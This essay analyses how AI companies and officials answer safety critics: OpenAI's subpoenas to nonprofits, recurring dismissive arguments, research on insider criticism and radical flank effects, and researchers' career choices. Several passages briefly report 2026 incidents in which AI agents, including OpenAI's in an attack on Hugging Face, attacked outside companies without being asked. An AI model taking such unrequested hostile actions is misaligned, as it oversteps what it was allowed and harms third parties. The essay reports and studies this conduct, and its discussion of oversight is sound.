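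Well-meaning employees can also misjudge what is safe to share. A safety researcher might remove the obvious secrets from a document but leave a detail from which a specialist at a rival company could learn which approach worked. Outside evaluation also depends on employees respecting confidentiality. OpenAI let METR see sensitive records under a contract that allowed OpenAI to check what METR published. If employees could pass on more in private chats, OpenAI would have less control over the material and might admit fewer evaluators next time.

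I think these arguments justify a strict rule and dismissal for a serious breach, but they are a much weaker defence of unclear rules. Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face inquiry during it, so Korbak could have broken a rule that didn't exist when he started. Confidentiality is also no reason for OpenAI to refuse to tell Korbak what he did wrong, since he already knows what he told METR.

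### Subpoenas to nonprofit critics

In 2025, OpenAI used a lawsuit to demand documents from people at other organisations. That August, a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner and served him with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, which Fortune described as a three-person nonprofit. Encode was co-sponsoring the California safety bill SB 53. OpenAI's lawyers wanted Calvin's private messages with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He waited until Governor Newsom had signed the bill, then published his account on X on 10 October.

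Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, had received a similar demand. He wrote that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofit critics that had received subpoenas, including the Future of Life Institute.

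OpenAI issued the subpoenas in the lawsuit that Elon Musk had brought against it. The company had countersued, accusing Musk of harassment, and suspected that he was backing some of its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas on X, noting that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the case and arguing that it was reasonable to ask who was funding the group.

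OpenAI could fairly ask whether Musk was funding Encode, which had chosen to enter the case. Both groups denied that Musk funded them. Johnston wrote that if OpenAI had just asked him, he would have answered "man I wish". But OpenAI didn't obviously need Calvin's messages to legislators about a safety bill to find out whether Musk was funding Encode. It demanded them while the legislature was still debating the bill, which would regulate OpenAI.

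A subpoena of this kind is easy to issue, because lawyers for either side in an American federal lawsuit can send one without asking a judge first. If the recipient objects in writing, the lawyers must decide whether to ask the court to enforce it. A small nonprofit has to pay for legal advice even to refuse, and its few staff have to stop their other work to deal with the demand. Johnston said that insurers had also refused to cover The Midas Project because of the subpoena. A single lawsuit could ruin an uninsured watchdog that publishes accusations against rich companies.

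One of the sharpest objections came from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment. He had opposed protection for leaks in 2024, so he was not a reflexive critic. He replied on X to Calvin's account that, "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", he had to say it didn't seem great. He added that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

The subpoenas did not stop the critics. SB 53 became law, and Calvin said he had not handed over the messages. The subpoenas also drew much more attention to the groups' complaints about OpenAI. OpenAI may still have discouraged other small organisations from criticising it, but this is hard to measure because groups that decide to stay quiet rarely say so.

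Achiam kept his job at first. In February 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded his mission alignment team and made him "chief futurist". OpenAI described this as part of a routine reorganisation, and no public evidence connects the change to what he wrote about the subpoenas.

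## The arguments used to dismiss critics

OpenAI's subpoenas drew attention to the groups that received them. Giving people a reason not to listen to critics takes less effort than subpoenaing them and is less likely to backfire. Six arguments for dismissing critics recur in disputes over AI safety. Each has a serious version, and some of the people who used them partly agreed with the critic.

### No specifics

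On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published the Right to Warn letter, asking for more freedom to speak about risks. Platformer wrote the same day that anyone hoping for startling allegations would be disappointed. Daniel Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in that day's New York Times concerned Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in Bing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer also complained that people who sign such letters don't connect their fears to particular products and decisions, and say little about what safe development would look like.

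In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) made a fuller case against Jacob Coxon's resignation thread. Coxon named no project that a regulator could stop and no executive who should step down, and he published no emails showing that managers had ignored a warning. Officials can do little with a general fear. The journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom Forlini quotes, argued that such vagueness would frighten the public into supporting "terrible policy". Forlini still thought the warning had value, partly because a thread with few details might make it easier for other researchers to speak.

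The usual reply is that employees have signed agreements not to reveal the details. Platformer acknowledged this, and the letter's signers were asking for permission to give the details that the column found missing. But critics can sometimes be specific without leaking anything, as Jan Leike was when he left OpenAI in 2024 and complained about computing power that the company had publicly promised his team. More detail also doesn't always mean more proof. Platformer preferred a 165-page paper that Leopold Aschenbrenner published on the day of the letter, although it considered his hypotheses untestable for now.

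### A hidden motive

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was answering a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and he blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

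Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. As Fortune (2026) explained it, the charge is that Anthropic frightens the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and that these rules then eliminate startups and makers of open-source models. Strict rules could have this effect even if everyone at Anthropic were sincere, because the cost of compliance often depends little on a company's size. If a law cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with $7 billion in annual revenue, roughly Anthropic's rate at the time of Sacks's first post, would spend less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while a startup with $10 million in revenue would spend half.

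Dario Amodei answered on 21 October with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He said that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He slightly overstated the exemption, because a smaller company that trains a very large model still has some duties under SB 53. But the exemption removes most of the problem, since the same $5 million would be only 1 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

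The charge is therefore weak against SB 53. It is stronger against an industry-wide slowdown, which would protect whichever company was ahead when it began. Anthropic's interest in a slowdown still wouldn't show that its warnings are false. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in startups gain from light regulation, but that doesn't make him wrong either. Amodei had anticipated the accusation when Anthropic backed SB 53, telling KQED that the company didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" it.

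Individual critics face the same suspicion. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire suggested that Anthropic might have "deployed" Coxon to win regulation that would hold back its competitors, and that he might be advertising AI's power to enrich himself. The shareholdings he described to Axios give little support to the idea that he was seeking personal profit. He had no vested Anthropic shares, and he owned shares in OpenAI, which he was accusing of recklessness.

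The article's other evidence was that officers of three advocacy groups had shared Coxon's post within 15 minutes, and that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded all three groups or their affiliates. Groups that campaign on AI risk would probably have shared such a post anyway, and the common funding, though relevant, doesn't show that anyone arranged the resignation. Coxon denied in a Fox News interview that he had coordinated it with a third party.

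### An invented fear

On 14 September 2026, Trump called the idea that AI might take over the world or destroy humanity a "HOAX". According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that he listed the fear alongside the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. The week before, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the alarm about AI was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections and to competition from open-source AI.

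A more careful sceptic would call the fear exaggerated rather than invented. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, takes roughly that view. The Daily Wire article speculates about motives, but it also reasonably objects that breaking into a website is very different from killing everyone, and that Coxon did not explain the steps in between. It adds that many of the most dangerous systems, such as the controls of nuclear power stations, are not connected to the internet.

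That objection needs a technical answer, and the break-outs of 2026 provide only part of one. They showed that AI agents could attack outside companies without being asked to, but not that agents could destroy humanity. The claim that the fear is a hoax is much easier to reject. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks said publicly that they shared the fear while both still worked at Anthropic. It also predates the 2026 elections by years. In the 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

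Trump's position was also inconsistent. In the same series of posts, he took credit for stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, and his administration had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. This is a good question, but it counts against Sacks's theory, which depends on the regulation being profitable.

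### Out-of-date knowledge

In May 2024, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had left OpenAI's board after trying to remove Sam Altman, criticised his leadership in The Economist. Two of the directors who replaced them, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied there on 30 May (date inferred from Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman*, 2024). They wrote that in six months of nearly daily contact with the company they had found Altman "highly forthcoming", and regretted that Toner kept returning to matters an outside law firm had already examined. They contrasted their current knowledge of the company with her past knowledge, though they didn't call her ignorant of it.

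The objection that a former employee's knowledge is out of date is often fair. Someone who left a frontier company a year ago has not seen its current models, safeguards or managers. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months when he resigned, so he had left OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. He could not have known from experience how OpenAI changed its procedures afterwards.

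But the objection applies only to claims about the present. Toner had accused Altman of misleading the old board, which Taylor and Summers had not been on. A chief executive who has just been fired also has good reason to be open with the directors who reinstated him. Taylor and Summers had better evidence in the law firm's review, which drew on dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents, though OpenAI published only a summary. When a former employee's claim concerns the present, current staff can confirm or correct it, as Hubinger and Marks did for Coxon within a day.

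### A less careful rival

In February 2026, Jared Kaplan used this argument to explain why version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had dropped the company's promise to pause, saying that competitors were "blazing ahead". Sacks had applied it to countries the previous October. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Sacks telling a conference that China was the only other country with the talent, resources and expertise to beat the United States in AI.

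Someone can share all of a critic's fears and still argue that a careful company shouldn't slow down, because a careless one might take the lead. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent if the careful company leads and 15 per cent if the careless one does, and that the careless one has a 40 per cent chance of leading. The total risk is then 9 per cent (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15). Slowing down might cut the risk if the careful company leads from 5 to 3 per cent, but make the careless one more likely to lead. If the careless company's chance of leading rises to 70 per cent, the total risk grows to 11.4 per cent. If it rises to only 45 per cent, the total falls to 8.4 per cent. The total stays at 9 per cent if the chance rises to 50 per cent.

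The argument therefore depends on how much of its lead a company would lose, and people who use it rarely give a figure. They also decide for themselves which companies are careless. Each company can make the same argument about the others, so several companies can end up racing even though they all fear the race.

People who agree about the race can disagree about what determines who wins. Amodei argued in his 2025 statement that selling advanced American chips to China would help China far more than a state law that applied only to the largest companies. Altman went further after Amodei's essay in September 2026, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". OpenAI then paused some training, although Lau and colleagues report no similar commitment from SpaceXAI or Google DeepMind. A company that fears its competitors can still slow down for a while,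 but a short pause is weak evidence of how much a company would lose from a long one.

### Agreement without much change

OpenAI's spokeswoman responded to the 2024 letter by saying, "We agree that rigorous debate is crucial given the significance of this technology", as quoted by Platformer. The signers had asked for four specific commitments, not for agreement that debate was important.

A company may sincerely agree and still have good reasons to act slowly. It may already be working on the problem, or it may accept the aim but think the proposed remedy would do harm. OpenAI had opened an anonymous reporting line before the letter appeared, so its answer had some substance. In September 2026, it agreed that the industry needed to slow down, then paused some training.

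But agreeing with a critic can also end an argument the company would otherwise have to win. Journalists no longer have a dispute to report, and a critic who keeps pressing can look unreasonable. Platformer described a related habit at technology companies of breaking up a team whose members have complained and announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility. A critic's best defence is to ask the company for a commitment with a deadline.

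### What evidence can settle

| Argument | Facts that would help to settle it | What the critic can't refute |
|---|---|---|
| No specifics | Whether the critic names dates, decisions or documents | A demand for details the company forbids anyone to publish |
| Hidden motive | Shareholdings, donors, and which companies a proposed rule would exempt | The claim that signs of sincerity are part of the plan |
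| Invented fear | Earlier statements, surveys and records of incidents | The claim that everyone who confirms the fear belongs to the conspiracy |
| Out-of-date knowledge | When the critic left, and what current staff or evaluators report | The claim that secret improvements have solved the problem |
| Less careful rival | The size of the lead, and competitors' safeguards | A forecast of what competitors would do during a slowdown |
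| Agreement | The company's later conduct, compared with the request | A promise with no deadline |

The Daily Wire article shows how an argument can move from the second column to the third. When Hubinger and Marks supported Coxon, the article proposed that their support made the regulatory capture theory more plausible. If they had contradicted him, their denials would have counted against him too, so asking more witnesses can't test the accusation.

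Arguments that are fair separately can together rule out every critic. Current employees can be discounted because confidentiality keeps them from giving details, former employees because their knowledge is out of date, and outsiders because they never had inside knowledge. A safety researcher who does share details may be accused of mishandling sensitive information, the reason OpenAI gave NPR for its October firings. A company that uses several of these arguments at once should be able to say whose criticism it would accept, and in what form. Access for outside evaluators is one possible answer.

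### Experiments on who may criticise a group

People also judge criticism by who makes it, even when the words are identical. *It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson, 2002) showed this in three experiments. In the first, Australians read a script in which a speaker made either negative or positive comments about Australia. The researchers told some readers that the speaker was Australian and others that the speaker was a foreigner. Readers tolerated the criticism surprisingly well from an Australian but became defensive when it came from a foreigner.

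The second experiment found the same pattern when the group was university students instead of Australians. The third investigated the cause and found that people considered criticism from insiders more legitimate and more constructive. Psychologists call the pattern the intergroup sensitivity effect.

*Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside* (Hornsey and Imani, 2004) describes three more experiments, which tested whether Australians take criticism of their country better from each other because they know it better than foreigners do. In the first two, Australians judged criticism from fellow Australians and from foreigners with different amounts of experience of the country, and the foreigners' experience made no difference. According to a University of Queensland press release (2004), foreign critics who had lived and worked in Australia for several years met as much defensiveness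 as those who had never been there. The response depended on whether the audience thought the critic meant to be constructive. In the third experiment, however, a lack of experience could count against an insider.

Thürmer and McCrea (2021) warn in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* that the classic studies were "largely underpowered", meaning they had too few participants to give reliable results. Most also asked people how they felt instead of observing what they did. Similar findings for several kinds of group make the effect more believable, but its size is uncertain.

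### What the experiments predict for people who resign

These experiments tested members and outsiders but not people who had just left a group, so applying them to resignations is an inference. If former colleagues no longer see the critic as one of them, years of experience at the company may earn the critic little credit, and the same warning should persuade them more when it comes from someone who stayed. That would help explain why Hubinger's and Marks's support mattered so much to Coxon's reception, though their seniority and current knowledge could also explain it.

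Colleagues who still see a critic as an insider can hold a short career at the company against them. Coxon could be dismissed both for having left Anthropic and for having worked there only briefly. A critic who joins a competitor, as Leike did, will probably meet more resistance at the old company than one who joins no other company.

Resigning in public probably also makes former colleagues less receptive to a critic's warning. Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues (2005), in *Keeping it in-house*, found that people thought it less appropriate for insiders to criticise their group in front of outsiders. In another pair of experiments, insiders had an advantage over outsiders when they spoke in private but lost it before a large public audience. The public may react better than former colleagues do. Sutton, Elder and Douglas (2006), in *Reactions to internal and external criticism of outgroups*,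 found that people preferred internal critics even when the group being criticised was not their own. A person who resigns could therefore seem like an insider to the public and an outsider to the colleagues who could act on the warning.

Accusations about motive or conduct are likely to be especially damaging, because the insider's advantage depends on trust. In *Responses to within‐group criticism*, Tarrant and Campbell found in two studies that people judged a group's internal critics more harshly if those critics had previously broken its norms. An unrelated accusation of leaking could thus weaken a researcher's warning.

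*Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism* (Adelman and Dasgupta, 2018) reports three experiments in which insiders lost their advantage when members felt that their group was under threat, because members became more suspicious of the critics' motives. Reminding people that dissent and free speech are important made them more open to criticism despite the threat. A company's executives could easily give their staff that reminder after an incident.

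## Whether critics do more from inside or outside the industry

If colleagues trust insiders more than outsiders, critics have a reason to stay at a company, or at least on good terms with it. In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) describes this inside game as winning the trust of people at a frontier company and looking for compromises with them, and the outside game as building political pressure and accepting that the company may become hostile. He thinks both are necessary, but that people who worry about AI safety put too much effort into the inside game.

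### What critics gain by staying close

Employees learn about dangers before anyone else can. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, summarises an Axios report of 24 November that drew on more than two dozen sources. According to the report, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and even whether to train new ones. Outside campaigners could not take part in that debate and heard about it only because insiders talked to a reporter.

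A few people with technical knowledge can also change an outdated demand quickly, while a mass campaign has to persuade thousands of supporters first. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* gives the example of a campaign to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, a demand that later models have made unworkable.

Insiders can also make many small improvements that never become news. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that even ten worried people inside a reckless company could reduce the danger if they chose measures that required little enough effort for their colleagues to accept. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had a similar hope when he left a large funder of AI safety work to help design Claude's character (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). A good change to that character could affect every conversation Claude has, and few outside critics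 could achieve as much.

People who work quietly with governments have also had successes. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with helping to produce President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. It also credits safety researchers inside AI companies with winning substantial computing power for their work. But small gains add up only if later presidents and chief executives keep them. President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. OpenAI reportedly never kept its promise of computing power to Jan Leike's team.

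### The charge of lending credibility

Remmelt Ellen, who has supported the training programme AI Safety Camp, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that Anthropic's founders had acted as "moderate accelerationists". Before they left OpenAI, Dario Amodei and several of the others helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3. They also published research on scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. Ellen thinks this work started the race that the founders later warned about.

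He answers three of the reasons people gave for building larger models:

- Somebody else would soon have done it. Ellen replies that Google and Chinese companies held back until ChatGPT succeeded.
- A careful team that got ahead would have time to make its models safe. He replies that OpenAI published and sold the results, so competitors could follow.
- Waiting would let computing hardware accumulate and make later progress more sudden. He replies that buying more chips led manufacturers to produce more.

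Ellen also blames the people who trusted the founders. Wealthy supporters of AI safety invested in Anthropic, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours recommended jobs there. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. The next month, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a model ten times as capable as the best then available.

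Ellen describes his essay as one-sided. Its weakest part is his guess that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Nobody can check this, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT almost two years after Amodei left. His argument about credibility is stronger, because Anthropic's staff had told people that its safety policy was binding, and some of those people supported the company partly for that reason.

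Sarah Myers West, who had read that policy as a promise to stop, is co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies. The institute warned in 2023 that relying on audits could entrench the industry's power and distract from stronger remedies. On this view, a sympathetic critic can do harm even when every criticism is correct, because the public stops asking for a law once it sees somebody responsible checking.

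PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, objects to treating any frontier company as an ally. Felix de Simone, an organising director at its American branch, told Transformer that some people in AI safety still divide the companies into "good guys" and "bad guys", although all of them are in the same race. He compared this to when climate campaigners trusted oil companies. The comparison is a useful warning, but it leaves out differences between the companies. If critics condemned Anthropic and DeepSeek equally, neither would gain anything by publishing a better safety framework.

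Sympathetic critics also have a legitimacy problem. A loyal opposition in Parliament can win an election and form the next government, but safety researchers can't vote out a chief executive, and the public elected neither side. If a company consults only people who accept that it should build superhuman AI, they will discuss how to build it but never whether to. Insiders can ask whether to build it, as Micah Carroll of OpenAI did when he wrote that the world might need an indefinite ban, but neither he nor his managers can speak for the public.

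### Jobs, funding and access

Critics may also hold back because they depend on the industry. Evaluators need access to models, and many other people in AI safety need jobs or grants. Douglas argues that the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has spent almost all its AI governance money on the inside game and has never directly funded campaigns for a pause. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on the board. PauseAI says it has run on about $600,000 since 2023, a fiftieth of that grant. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, complains of a similar shortage of funding for public campaigning in general. Gates used to run such a campaign, and so has experienced the shortage and sympathizes with the people asking for money.

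Career concerns can also discourage criticism. Douglas reports that young researchers compete for mentors at frontier companies, and that some apply for safety fellowships mainly to get a job at one. He has also heard people worry about antagonising Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic, as does Carlsmith. Carlsmith wrote that he was speaking only for himself, but he showed his farewell essay to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it. That may have been simple courtesy, but a critic with no employer to consider could skip it.

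These examples show that many people have ties to the companies, but they don't show that the ties made their criticism milder. Someone who already believes that a company can build AI safely is more likely to take a job there, and would probably have criticised it gently anyway. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to compare what the same people said before and after they joined.

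Recent events also suggest that insiders do not always keep quiet. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that elite researchers were leading a revolt at their own companies. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly supported Jacob Coxon's warning while Anthropic was paying them. I think financial dependence probably has more effect on junior researchers, who are easier to replace and have not yet secured the job they want. Outsiders are also least likely to notice their silence.

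Holly Elmore, head of PauseAI's American branch, has said that people who understand AI safety tend not to like protesting. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic action. On 2 December, 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Many people in AI safety share his fear but would never join him, perhaps because they think such protests would make their own proposals look extreme.

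### Whether radicals help moderates

Research on the radical flank effect suggests that radical protest may help more moderate critics. If protesters blockade an office, a researcher who asks for better monitoring may look reasonable by comparison. But the public might instead blame the whole movement for the blockade.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested both possibilities. In the first, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group. The researchers separately varied the group's goal (improving conditions on farms or ending the eating of animals completely) and its methods (holding peaceful marches or blocking traffic and drenching meat trucks in animal blood). Every participant then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The second experiment used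 the same design with 1,656 people and two climate groups.

| | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the moderate group after reading about peaceful activists | 5.01 | 69.3 |
| Support for the moderate group after reading about radical methods | 5.25 | 73.2 |

In both experiments, support for the moderate group rose by about a seventh of a standard deviation, a small effect. The radical group lost much more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical methods cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop four times the size of the moderates' gain. Simpson and colleagues found no sign that support for the wider cause fell.

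Radical methods produced this effect, but a radical goal alone did not significantly raise support for the moderates. In AI, most of the radicals have extreme demands but use conventional methods. Nate Soares, for example, campaigns with a book and interviews. These results give little reason to expect that his demand for a halt by itself makes pacing more popular with the public. Lawmakers and company staff may respond differently, because they pay closer attention to each group's demands.

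The experiments also made the effect more likely to appear, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. In real politics, people may hear about the groups weeks apart, and opponents will try to convince the public that they are the same people.

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in a real campaign in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. The researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after the protests. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, within two weeks. Sam Nadel of Social Change Lab, the research group behind the study, wrote in Big Issue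 that people exposed to the protests were also more likely to volunteer, give to charity or contact their MP.

People weren't randomly assigned to hear about the protest, so this is weaker causal evidence than the experiments. Growing interest in the climate may have led people both to notice Just Stop Oil and to warm to Friends of the Earth, and a United Nations climate summit was under way that month. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) describes the support from real events as very small.

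Researchers disagree about how much extreme protest damages its cause. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments, on movements including animal rights and opposition to abortion, in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause. But *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) reports two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which disruptive tactics could turn people against the activists without reducing support for the climate movement. The results may differ partly because concern about the climate was already widespread.

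### What this means for AI campaigns

No published study seems to have tested the radical flank effect on a campaign about AI. The climate results may not carry over, because most people have held an opinion on climate change for years and are still forming one on AI. Hunger strikes also differ from the methods in the experiments because they harm only the striker. Cathy Rogers, a researcher on the Just Stop Oil survey, told Transformer that radical action could raise the profile of the subject, but that violence could taint the whole movement. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist linked to the group Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

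A survey before and after a large AI protest would be fairly cheap and could include questions about support for pacing or outside evaluation. But it would measure only public opinion. Unlike Friends of the Earth, which needs supporters, an embedded evaluator needs a contract with the company. Public opinion can influence companies through lawmakers, customers and recruits. PauseAI says a member of the European Parliament told it that she agreed with its concerns but couldn't act without public support. None of these studies tracked whether public opinion went on to affect a company's decision.

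Berglund and colleagues examined government policy and found that Just Stop Oil had made new oil and gas licences a more prominent issue and forced politicians to take a position. The group stopped its disruptive protests in 2025, saying that it had won its demand for an end to new licences. But it could not control what people heard about it. A news database filed almost as many articles mentioning the group under tennis as under climate change, because protesters had disrupted Wimbledon. AI protesters could similarly get people talking about hunger strikes but not about model security.

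### Two careers

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR, an independent group. Three days after Coxon resigned, he published *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He wrote that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck.

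At Anthropic, Benton could try to fix a problem himself and argue with the colleagues who had caused it. But he could directly improve only one company, and he thought the problem lay in the competition between companies. At METR, he can help assess several companies and tell the public what he finds, within the limits of each contract. He can no longer change a model or a safeguard himself, and he depends on companies to give METR access. His knowledge of Anthropic should help him ask better questions, though some readers will wonder how hard he would be on former colleagues.

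At OpenAI, Jan Leike could press executives directly for computing power, though without much success. He joined Anthropic in May 2024 and announced that his new team would study how to supervise AI systems too capable for people to check unaided. The move gave Anthropic an experienced leader, but it ended whatever influence he had over launches at OpenAI, and any later criticism he made of OpenAI would come from a competitor's employee.

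His research can still help OpenAI if Anthropic publishes it and OpenAI chooses to use it. Benton's move left him more able to influence Anthropic, his old employer, because METR now has staff working inside the company who can reach conclusions it can't veto.
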